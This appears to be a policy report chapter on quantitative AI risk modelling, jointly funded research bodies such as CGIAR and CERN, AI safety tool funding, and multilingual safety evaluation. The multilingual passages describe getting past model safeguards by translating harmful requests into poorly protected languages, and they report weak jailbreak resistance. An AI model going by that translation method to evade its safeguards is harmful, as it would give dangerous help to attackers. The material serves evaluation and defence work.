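AI developers usually manage risk with thresholds, adding safeguards when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. This approach does not measure how much harm the ability would cause or how much the safeguards would reduce it. A risk model tries to estimate both by tracing how an AI system's abilities could lead to real-world harm.

In one of the first systematic attempts, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Their scenarios ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the team, including Murray, work for SaferAI, a French non-profit. For each scenario they calculated:

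expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then broke the chance of success into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attacker might have to get into a network, move between its computers and encrypt the files. Each step has a probability of success given that the attacker completed the one before, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

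Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make five attempts a year. If the three steps have probabilities of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success does $1 million of damage, expected harm is $50 million a year. Now suppose AI tools raise the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to six, the success rate to 15 per cent and the damage per success to $1.1 million. Expected harm more than doubles, to about $119 million a year, although no single factor grew by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so a modeller who sets all four factors 25 per cent too high will overstate the harm by 144 per cent.

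Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers got no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then linked the factors to AI systems' scores on two sets of tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how successfully and at what cost.

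The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed one another's reasoning in a workshop and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and calculated the harm each time, which produced a spread of possible results.

This takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required each expert to make 50 estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

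In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm rose significantly further when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve all the test tasks they used. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

The results are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the human experts expected a far larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of attackers. One human expert, who had apparently overlooked the starting value, gave an estimate a third as large.

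A flaw in the method may partly explain why AI reduced expected harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might hinder skilled hackers, but they also tended to leave out rare, very large losses that the starting estimates had included. Leaving out those losses lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

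*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a narrower study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts about self-spreading malicious software. When they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

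Nuclear safety analysts started with similarly disputed numbers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its work, compares AI today with nuclear power before 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic calculation of reactor accident risks. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, beginning with a small loss of coolant that operators misread. The study had ranked small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. Its ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimates of total risk, and the same may be true of the first models of AI risk.

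### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Earthquake modellers can draw on centuries of records and on geological traces of older earthquakes, but general-purpose AI has been in wide use for only about four years. If a type of catastrophe has not happened in T years, the record rules out only frequencies above about 3/T a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only frequencies above about 0.75 a year. It would take 1,500 years without an event to show that it was as rare as the extreme one in the earlier table.

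Breaking a disaster into steps helps analysts estimate its risk, because some of the steps happen often. Nuclear analysts had never seen most of the accidents they modelled, but they knew how often pumps and valves failed. Cybersecurity researchers have some data on how often people fall for phishing emails. The method works less well for loss of control of an AI system, because researchers have only a few incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, from which to estimate how likely any step is.

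Unlike faults and clouds, attackers also respond to defences. Suppose 80 hackers use one method and 20 use another, and each causes $1 million of damage a year. A simple model that ignores this response predicts that blocking the first method will cut losses from $100 million to $20 million. If half of the blocked hackers switch to the other method and cause as much damage as before, losses fall only to $60 million. Defenders adapt too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that the ability to find a software flaw helps both those who exploit it and those who fix it. An AI system that makes attacks easier could therefore reduce total harm if defenders get to use it first.

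AI incidents may also be less independent than the catastrophe formula assumes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that cyberattacks can spread through connected systems. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million, their average total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, the total will usually be close to that. But if the companies all rely on the same AI model and one flaw would hit them all at once, they face a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion together. The average is the same in both cases, so a body that counted only the average would miss this danger.

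The systems change quickly as well. Murray and colleagues ran their last simulations in October 2025. If the trend cited by the UN's AI panel has held, the software tasks that AI can complete have become four to eleven times longer in the 14 months since. Linking risk to test scores helps because modellers can enter a new score without asking the experts again. But once AI systems solve every task in a test, the score stops rising while their abilities continue to grow. Someone then has to find harder tests and survey the experts again.

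Much of the evidence is secret. Hackers do not publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. RAINS also relied on participants for data, but monitoring stations could measure pollution arriving from abroad. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how often the agents an AI company uses internally break their instructions.

The AI models also omit the cost of prevention. RAINS was useful to negotiators partly because it estimated what each plan would cost their governments. Murray and colleagues estimate the harm from attacks but not the cost of preventing them, such as the price of better security or the sales a company loses by delaying a release. The cost of delay may matter most to a company in a race. Without these figures, a model can help identify the biggest danger but not the cheapest way to reduce it.

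### What a shared body could supply now

A non-regulatory body could begin with incident data, as long as it also collected the number of uses. Suppose one developer reports 12 serious incidents in 60 million agent runs and another reports three in 5 million. The rates are 0.2 and 0.6 incidents per million runs, so the second developer's agents are three times as likely to cause a serious incident on a given run, despite its lower count. Such figures are scarce even for common crimes. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated scams and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

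Shared scenarios would cost little to write. The body could publish a standard description of each type of attack or accident, including who causes it, whom it harms and which steps it requires, much as GEM's scheme standardises descriptions of buildings. Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios could be a starting point, but they cover only cyberattacks and measure only economic harm. The body would have to add accidents, biological weapons and loss of control, and decide how to count deaths.

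The body could also maintain open software for the calculations. As with Oasis, a company could run the shared program on its own computers, keep its records private and release only the result. This would protect secrets better than it would prevent cheating, because outsiders would still have to trust the company's inputs unless an auditor checked them.

A paid, permanent panel of experts would address the shortage of volunteers. Its members could make many small forecasts each year, such as the number of successful ransomware attacks on hospitals, and the body could publish how accurate those forecasts were. Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check. If no worm causes $10 billion of damage in 2026, that will hardly show whether the right probability was 5 or 15 per cent.

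Rival governments could use all of this without first agreeing on the size of the risk. Suppose American and Chinese experts both use the three-event list from the earlier table and disagree only about how often the extreme event happens. One side estimates 0.002 times a year and the other 0.02. Their estimates of the average yearly loss are then 5 and 23, and the entire difference comes from that one number, so they know what to investigate next. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

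Rivals would find it hardest to share a model of attacks by governments. To estimate the risk of AI-assisted espionage, the United States and China would each have to disclose something about the skill of their hackers, and neither would have much reason to be honest. Accidents and criminal attacks are better subjects for a first joint model, because both governments are potential victims and neither has to reveal what its spies can do.

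## Does jointly funded research produce tools that people use?

Incident data, attack scenarios and open software could help rival governments compare their estimates of AI risk. But they need funding every year, and the money is wasted if nobody uses the results. Governments have already jointly funded large-scale research in two fields, through organisations that have no power to regulate. CGIAR, a network of international research centres, has bred crops for poorer countries since 1971. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has built particle accelerators since the 1950s.

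### How CGIAR's crops reach farmers

By the late 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford foundations were supporting four crop research centres, including one for rice in the Philippines and one for maize and wheat in Mexico. Costs were rising, so the foundations asked governments to help fund the centres. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) reprints an account of how American legislators had opposed aid for foreign crops that might compete with American ones. Canada's government refused to fund the rice centre while unsold Canadian wheat was piling up. Donors finally formed CGIAR in 1971.

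A centre's breeders might cross wheat plants to breed a variety that resists a new fungus. They send the seed to national research agencies, which adapt it to local conditions, and farmers then decide whether to plant it. The centres also keep 11 seed banks that supply breeders everywhere with raw material.

Farmers widely use crop technologies developed with the centres. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), a report from two organisations that support the centres, puts the area under these technologies at 221 million hectares, about two-thirds the size of India, and values the gain at $47 billion a year. However, CGIAR's *New report* notes that the new crops can lower prices, so farmers who do not adopt them may earn less than before.

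CGIAR's 15 centres had a combined budget of about $1 billion in 2024. Donors can give to the whole research programme, to one part of it, or directly to a centre for a particular project. Only about a third of the money goes through the first two routes, which CGIAR calls pooled funding. A council of funders and developing countries approves the pooled budget, a board oversees the central office, and the centres have their own boards.

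Donors used to leave more of the choices to the scientists. Alston and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the money came without restrictions in 1971 and 50 per cent in 2000, and that the share has been very low since 2010. In December 2025, CGIAR (2025) expected $221 million in pooled money for 2026, compared with $344 million in the previous year's budget. By April, CGIAR (2026) had raised its forecast of pooled money for research programmes from $177 million to $229 million, but donors had earmarked $46 million of the extra $52 million for particular programmes.

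The centres also depend on a few large donors. The United States was the largest until the Trump administration dismantled its aid agency in 2025. This left a $60 million gap at the maize and wheat centre, according to the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). Other donors pulled back too, and the centre lost roughly 40 per cent of its budget (Pulitzer Center, *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science*, 2026). The State Department later promised a one-time $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. Mexican officials had worried that China might offer to rescue the centre and move it closer to China.

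### Where the ten-to-one estimate comes from

Alston and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on CGIAR research has produced about $10 of benefits, mainly through higher yields of staple crops. They discount future benefits by 5 per cent a year because the benefits arrive over decades. At that rate, $27 of benefits arriving 20 years after the spending counts as about $10.

The paper mainly collects other people's estimates. It converts 203 of them, from 78 studies of CGIAR research, to a common measure, and their median is 9.5 to 1. Adjusting statistically for differences between the studies gives about 10 to 1.

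As a check, they took nine large studies of particular successes, such as new rice varieties in Asia and the control of a cassava pest in Africa, and divided the credit in four steps:

1. The nine studies reported benefits worth $1,783 billion in total.
2. Alston and colleagues credited half of this, $891 billion, to public research, and the rest to other causes such as greater use of fertiliser.
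3. They gave CGIAR half of the public research share, or $446 billion, and left the other half to national agencies.
4. They divided CGIAR's share by everything it spent from 1960 to 2010, about $60 billion, which gives 7.5 to 1. Counting only the six centres that worked on the nine successes gives 10 to 1.

Both halves are assumptions. National agencies in developing countries spent about 43 times as much as CGIAR over the same period, and Alston and colleagues call it "adventurous" to give CGIAR half the credit. One study, on Asian rice, accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits, and without it the ratio falls from 7.5 to about 2.6.

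The finding that CGIAR was worth the money is much more certain than the figure of ten. CGIAR would have covered all its costs even if it deserved credit for only a thirtieth of the benefits in the nine studies.

There are other reasons to think ten is too high. Researchers prefer to evaluate successes, and Alston and colleagues observe that agencies commission more evaluations when their funding is under threat. Many studies also assume that research pays off sooner than it does, or ignore ideas borrowed from other countries. A study of 71 countries allowed for these problems and found an average return of about 4 to 1 for public agricultural research. Most of the evidence concerns crop breeding. There is little on the centres that joined after 1980 to work on subjects such as forests and fish, though those centres received almost 30 per cent of the budget in 2017.

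The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which campaigns for this kind of spending, paid for the study. *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022), the journal version, discusses most of these weaknesses.

National agencies' own research returned about as much per dollar as CGIAR's, a less noticed result that matters more for anyone designing an AI body. The ten-to-one figure is therefore good evidence for agricultural research but little evidence on whether countries should pool their money. The argument for pooling is that the centres do work that individual countries neglect, such as tracking diseases that cross borders or breeding crops for countries with weak research agencies. Donors can also gain. Alston and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that American farmers and consumers gained enough from CGIAR's wheat and rice to cover the cost of the whole system.

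### What CGIAR's supporters complain about

Some of CGIAR's harshest critics have supported it for decades. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* has a foreword by Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey, who head the two organisations behind it. The paper describes CGIAR's governance as "top-heavy, expensive, complicated" and says the network has taken on too many goals. CGIAR now has eight science programmes, another for spreading innovations, three "accelerators" and five "impact areas", which range from climate change to gender equality.

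The report recommends that the centres return to making farming more productive without damaging the environment, and that donors give at least 75 per cent of their money as general support. The report's sponsors want CGIAR to receive more money, so they have little reason to exaggerate its faults. In the 2026 pooled budget, $44 million of $221 million was for the central organisation, although this included $9 million for independent advice and evaluation and $4 million for research projects.

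The rice centre's founding director used to tell his staff that their purpose was to raise rice yields in Asia, not to do good science, though raising yields might require it. An AI body could adopt a similarly narrow aim, such as cutting the time a government needs to test a new model. That would make it easier to see whether the funding was achieving its purpose, and harder for each new donor to add a favourite subject.

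### CERN's machines and its contracts

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to pure scientific research, bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Each member state has one vote, however much it pays. Dues depend mainly on national income, and a country loses its vote if it owes more than two years' dues.

CERN's 25 member states owe CHF 1.23 billion for 2026, according to its *Member States' Contributions*. Germany, Britain and France pay almost half. Associate members, which include Brazil and India, together pay about CHF 43 million. When the CERN Council (2026) waived Ukraine's fee because of the war, the full members agreed to make up the loss.

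This income lets CERN plan machines that take decades to build. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that CERN's members hope to decide by 2028 whether to build its next large accelerator. The accelerator would have a 91-kilometre tunnel and cost about CHF 15 billion, which equals 12 years of all the members' fees, or 60 years of Germany's. Even a very rich country may not finish such a project by itself. The United States spent about $2 billion building a giant collider in Texas, then cancelled it in 1993.

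CERN's members get some of their money back through contracts. CERN spent CHF 633 million on goods and services in 2025. It compares each country's share of the supply contracts with its share of the budget. If Germany pays 20 per cent of the budget and its companies win 10 per cent of the contracts by value, its "return coefficient" is 0.5. A member with a coefficient below 1 is "poorly balanced". CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 members as poorly balanced for the year to February 2027, including Germany and Britain. France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, are well balanced.

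CERN gives companies from poorly balanced countries a second chance at some contracts. If a French company offers to make magnets for CHF 1 million and a Norwegian one asks for CHF 1.15 million, CERN can let the Norwegian company match the French price and take the contract. At least 60 per cent of the matching bid must originate in poorly balanced countries (Horridge, 2023), and the company's original bid must be within 20 per cent of the lowest, according to a CERN purchasing guide.

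CERN still pays the lowest price offered, but the French company may not bid next time. *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (Lara, 2023) acknowledged that the purchasing rules may reduce competition. Members agreed in 2024 to simplify purchases below certain values. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* says this let staff handle 65 purchases in about three months each instead of nine. It also says CERN met its target for distributing contracts among members, because only two had a coefficient (share of contracts divided by share of the budget) that averaged below 0.4 over four years. That test is generous, since a country paying 10 per cent of the budget could pass it with 4 per cent of the contracts.

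An AI body that promised members a share of its contracts would have a harder time. Many countries have companies that can pour concrete or machine metal parts, but few have any that can supply advanced AI chips or large-scale computing. The body would either buy from a few American and Asian suppliers or pay more for worse equipment.

### Why particle physics suited pooling

CERN makes its scientific publications free to read and reuse as soon as they appear. In 2012, its physicists confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted decades earlier. Members could share the results without any company losing sales, because the results had no commercial use, at least in the short term.

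CERN's most widely used product, the World Wide Web, was an accident. Tim Berners-Lee invented it there in 1989 to help physicists share information, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. Members got an excellent return on their fees, but they could not have planned for it, so supporters of a CERN for AI should not count on a similar accident.

CERN's convention also allows members to withhold any information whose release they think would harm their security. This exception matters little in particle physics, but in an AI laboratory it could cover most of what the other members wanted to know, from ways of breaking into computers to the weaknesses of a military model.

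CERN's members were also buying a machine that nobody else had, whereas a public AI laboratory would be buying a smaller version of machines that companies already own.

### Four conditions for success

CGIAR and CERN both survived, so studying them alone cannot prove what makes joint research succeed. A proper test would also include the laboratories and networks that closed. The records of CGIAR and CERN do support four conditions for success, some more strongly than others.

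**The work needs a resource that one country would struggle to provide.** At CERN this is the accelerator, but the resource need not be a single expensive machine. At CGIAR it is the seed collections and the contacts with farmers and scientists in many countries.

**Companies and governments have little to lose when others use the results.** Bayer, the world's largest supplier of seeds and farm chemicals, spends nearly $2.5 billion a year on agricultural research, mostly on products it can sell. It still relies on the maize and wheat centre to spot new crop diseases and help find remedies. A disease threatens all seed companies, so they can share a warning and still compete over seeds. Where the results threatened someone's sales, as in Canada and the United States in the 1960s, governments were slower to pay.

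**The money lasts as long as the work.** CERN is better evidence for this than CGIAR, which kept producing new crops even as donors restricted more of its funds. But crop breeding is slow, so CGIAR's present output may not yet reflect the damage from its present finances. Philip Pardey, one of the economists behind the ten-to-one estimate, told the Pulitzer Center that cuts made now will affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s.

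**Local users can adapt the product.** CGIAR's seed would be much less useful without national agencies to select the plants that suit local conditions. CGIAR counted 2,792 partners that contributed to its results in 2025. CERN's results need less adaptation, because a particle measurement is the same in Kenya as in Switzerland. AI safety tools are more like seed, since a test written in English may miss dangerous answers in Swahili.

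### Five attempts to fund AI safety tools

Governments, charities and companies have started several programmes that fund AI safety tools or research. The table shows the sums the sponsors announced, not the sums they have spent.

| Programme | Who pays | Money announced | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, released in May 2024 | The British government | Part of its AI safety institute's budget | Free software for running evaluations |
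| Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 | Britain's institute, with foreign public bodies, charities and companies | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Grants for research on keeping AI systems under control |
| AI Safety Fund, announced in October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists | Over $10 million | Grants to independent researchers |
| ROOST, launched in February 2025 | Technology companies and foundations | Over $27 million for its first four years | Free software for finding and reviewing harmful online content |
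| Current AI, launched in February 2025 | The French government, foundations and companies | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Money for open data and tools in the public interest |

Inspect has the best evidence of use. It saves testers from rewriting the same basic software. A tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a record that others can check. Anyone may use and change the code. METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test advanced AI, have adopted it, and Anthropic built Petri, a free tool for finding bad behaviour in models, on top of Inspect. Outside contributors have added a large library of ready-made tests.

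These users had alternatives, including METR's own earlier software, so their adoption of Inspect is better evidence that it is useful than a long list of partners would be. But they are specialists, and their choice of software does not show that AI has become safer.

The Alignment Project is closer to CGIAR in form, because several countries and donors contribute to one programme. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 it had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000. Many will produce papers rather than tools, and most are too recent to judge by whether people use their results.

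The Frontier Model Forum runs the AI Safety Fund, which has asked for proposals on biological risks, cybersecurity and AI agents. The fund is small for its purpose. Together, it and the Alignment Project will give researchers, over several years, about a twentieth of what CGIAR can spend in one year.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) and Current AI were both announced around the Paris AI summit. ROOST has about $7 million a year. Its tools include Osprey, which the chat service Discord first built to detect abuse and the social network Bluesky has adapted for its own use. The same kind of local adaptation made CGIAR's seed useful, but Osprey helps websites deal with harmful users and does not test frontier AI. Current AI is nominally much larger, but pledges at its launch came to only a sixth of its target. Its influence will depend on what it funds and whether people use the results.

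### Which AI tools pass

Open testing software easily meets three of the four conditions. Companies can share it and still compete over their models, testers can adapt it, and a few salaries will maintain it. It does not meet the first condition, because Britain could afford to build Inspect alone. An international body would add little by building a rival to Inspect. It could do more by paying for what Britain has less reason to provide, such as tests in languages few British people speak, or help for a ministry that has never run an evaluation. It could also promise to maintain the software if a future British government lost interest.

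Tests for local languages and conditions suit joint funding better. No one country can write good tests for all the others, but a common format lets each contribute its own and use the rest. OpenQuake, the shared earthquake software, works similarly. The body would have to pay local experts properly, because people in the poorest countries often speak the languages in which developers have tested their models least. It would also have to keep some questions secret, or developers could train their models on the answers.

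Research on open models, whose weights anyone can download, is also a fairly good candidate for joint funding. Universities can repeat the experiments, and a shared computing budget would let smaller countries take part. The main difficulty is that a method that controls one generation of models may fail on the next, so a single round of grants could leave developers with a tool that no longer works. Plant breeders face the same problem when a fungus evolves, but new AI models arrive much faster than new plant diseases.

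Work that needs access to unreleased models fails the second condition, because developers fear that rivals or attackers will learn from it. Developers can also withdraw access, which would disrupt the research even if its funding were secure. Outside users cannot adapt a tool to a model they are not allowed to see. A bigger budget would solve none of these problems. The researchers need a contract with the developer or a law that gives them access, and national AI safety institutes are better placed than a new international body to get either.

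The most ambitious research studies how dangerous behaviour develops while a very large model is being trained. It is the closest to CERN's work because it needs equipment that few countries can afford. But a laboratory that trained such a model would own something that companies and armies wanted, and its members would have to decide whether to share it, a decision CERN has never faced with the particles it studies.

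## Can shared datasets reduce bias in AI systems?

An AI system is biased when it serves some groups systematically worse than others. It may work poorly in their language, protect them less well from harmful answers, or repeat stereotypes about them. An international body could help by sharing training data and test data. Training data, the text, speech or images from which a model learns, can fill gaps where a model's existing data covers a language or group poorly. Test data, a set of questions or tasks with scoring rules, measures how much worse the model performs for one group than for another.

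Training a model on new data changes its weights and therefore its behavior, but test data has an effect only if someone acts on the score. A developer that learns its model gives more dangerous answers in Swahili than in English can add Swahili safety training, filter the answers, stop offering the model in Swahili, or ignore the result. Buyers can press the developer to act, as they do with voluntary standards. A health ministry, for example, could require a minimum score in its country's languages.

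Developers also have their own reason to act. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as hacking, warns that attackers can exploit weak safeguards in languages other than English. Someone who speaks only English can translate a dangerous request into a poorly protected language, then translate the answer back.

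### How many test questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of harmful requests in one language and 8 per cent in another. An institute that tries 50 requests in each can expect one unsafe answer in the first language and four in the second. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces, is large for so few requests:

standard error of the gap = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 50 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

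Chance often moves a result by up to two standard errors, so a gap of 6 points could easily be a fluke. With 1,000 requests in each language, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation for the same gap.

Few institutes can write 1,000 good requests alone, but if twenty institutes write 50 each and share them, every institute has 1,000. Each still has to translate and check the 950 it didn't write.

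However, the requests have to differ from one another. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful requests into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages by having an AI model vary the wording and swap in local names and organisations. This covers many languages inexpensively, but a thousand variants of twenty requests test a model less thoroughly than a thousand separate requests.

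A small test can still detect a large gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now fairly old model, on 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. If the model were equally safe in each language, a gap from English as large as Tagalog's would appear about 6 per cent of the time, and one as large as Swahili's less than 1 per cent. The test is therefore decent evidence that the model was less safe in Swahili than in English, but it cannot show whether the model was less safe in Swahili than in Tagalog.

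### What the safety institutes found when they pooled their languages

In February 2025 the network of AI safety institutes ran a joint test of this kind. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute led eight other participants in testing two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again.

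On average, human graders found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. Safeguards against jailbreaks were weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable.

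On privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Each language had at most 148 privacy prompts, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and picking the best of several languages exaggerates the gap. The 8-point gap may therefore be due to chance, though the 14-point gap is harder to explain that way.

The grading was a bigger problem than the sample size. The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone could make errors as large as the differences it wanted to measure. The AI grader's most common mistake was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Most languages also had only a few human graders, and Vij and colleagues based the results on one run per language.

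The network tested AI agents in nine languages in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes used two AI graders this time and collected more detailed notes from human graders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated grading was still least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. It found no later joint test that the network had published by November 2026. Without a repeat test, this work can't show whether developers used the results to fix anything.

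### Looking for stereotypes in nine Asian countries

Singapore also organised a search for stereotypes with partner institutes in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency, experts in linguistics, sociology and culture first listed the biases that mattered most in their countries. In November 2024, 54 of them met in Singapore and tried to draw biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in English and in their own languages. They wrote as ordinary users, without trying to trick the models. Another 308 people took part online in December.

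The experts in Singapore submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to produce the biased answer. Flattering questions were particularly effective, such as which South Korean province had the prettiest people or which Chinese city was the richest.

About 69 per cent of the accepted cases were in regional languages and 31 per cent in English. The models were not necessarily more than twice as biased in regional languages, because some participants wrote better prompts in their own language and the figures don't account for the number of attempts in each. Red-teaming is good at finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but measuring how common they are requires a fixed set of prompts, which IMDA planned to build from the results.

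IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. The exercise tested whether AI applications leak private data, so its results cannot show whether stereotypes became less common.

### Did new data narrow the gaps?

Three recent projects tried to reduce gaps by adding data, and all of them succeeded at least partly.

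In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained open models on text in 20 African languages, mixed with computer code, mathematics and machine-translated documents. Average scores in those languages rose by between 4 and 26 points out of 100, depending on the model. Languages outside the training data barely improved. When the researchers added 30 more languages, the average score rose from 32 to 49 in the five they could test, and scores in the original 20 did not fall. Most of the models got slightly worse in English and French. Llama 3.1's English score fell from 68 to 61, which accounts for part of the narrowing between its English and African-language scores.

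For *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), Google and its African partners recorded more than 5,000 people describing pictures in 19 African languages and transcribed about 2,340 hours of the recordings. Training on this transcribed speech cut the word error rate, the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken, from 98 to 43 for one model, from 51 to 42 for another, and from 122 to 51 for a third, Whisper. (The rate can exceed 100 because invented words count as mistakes.) These are large improvements, but a system that makes four or five mistakes in every ten words is still not good enough to take a patient's medical history.

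Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages while still answering harmless ones. The table compares four models before and after the training. The first two measures are averages across languages.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63 → 51 |
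| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84 → 69 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83 → 76 |

All four models became safer but worse at maths, and Olmo began refusing about a fifth of harmless requests. The refusal figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels they checked.

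Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, whereas the general language ability that Yu and colleagues measured did not. A model may need training data in a language to use it well, but once it can, its tendency to refuse dangerous requests seems to carry over. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this, since its method made models safer in languages with little digital text without any example answers in those languages. A shared fund might therefore do more good by paying for ordinary text and speech in many languages than by commissioning safety examples in every one.

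The quality of the data matters too. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that one team found naively translated training data made its safety system perform worse. Language data may also leave gaps in cultural knowledge. *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that models got African cultural questions wrong even in English.

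These training experiments used fairly small open models, but larger ones have similar gaps. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93 on translation between languages with plenty of data and 79 between those with little. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed each language's share of web text. The disadvantage for rare languages had shrunk with successive releases. Shared datasets and better training methods may both have contributed, but comparing finished models cannot separate their effects.

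### How journals made biologists share

Biologists have shared data on a much larger scale. In the early 1980s, scientists in Europe and the United States set up public databases of DNA sequences (the order of the chemical letters in genes), and Japan added a third. At first, staff copied sequences from printed articles, but they could not keep up. From the late 1980s, journals began to require authors to deposit their sequences and print the database's reference number in the article.

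The three databases, now the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, exchange new entries daily, so a sequence deposited in one is available in all three. Anyone may use the data for free, and no treaty obliges scientists to contribute. A similar journal rule helped build a separate archive of protein structures, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold to predict protein shapes.

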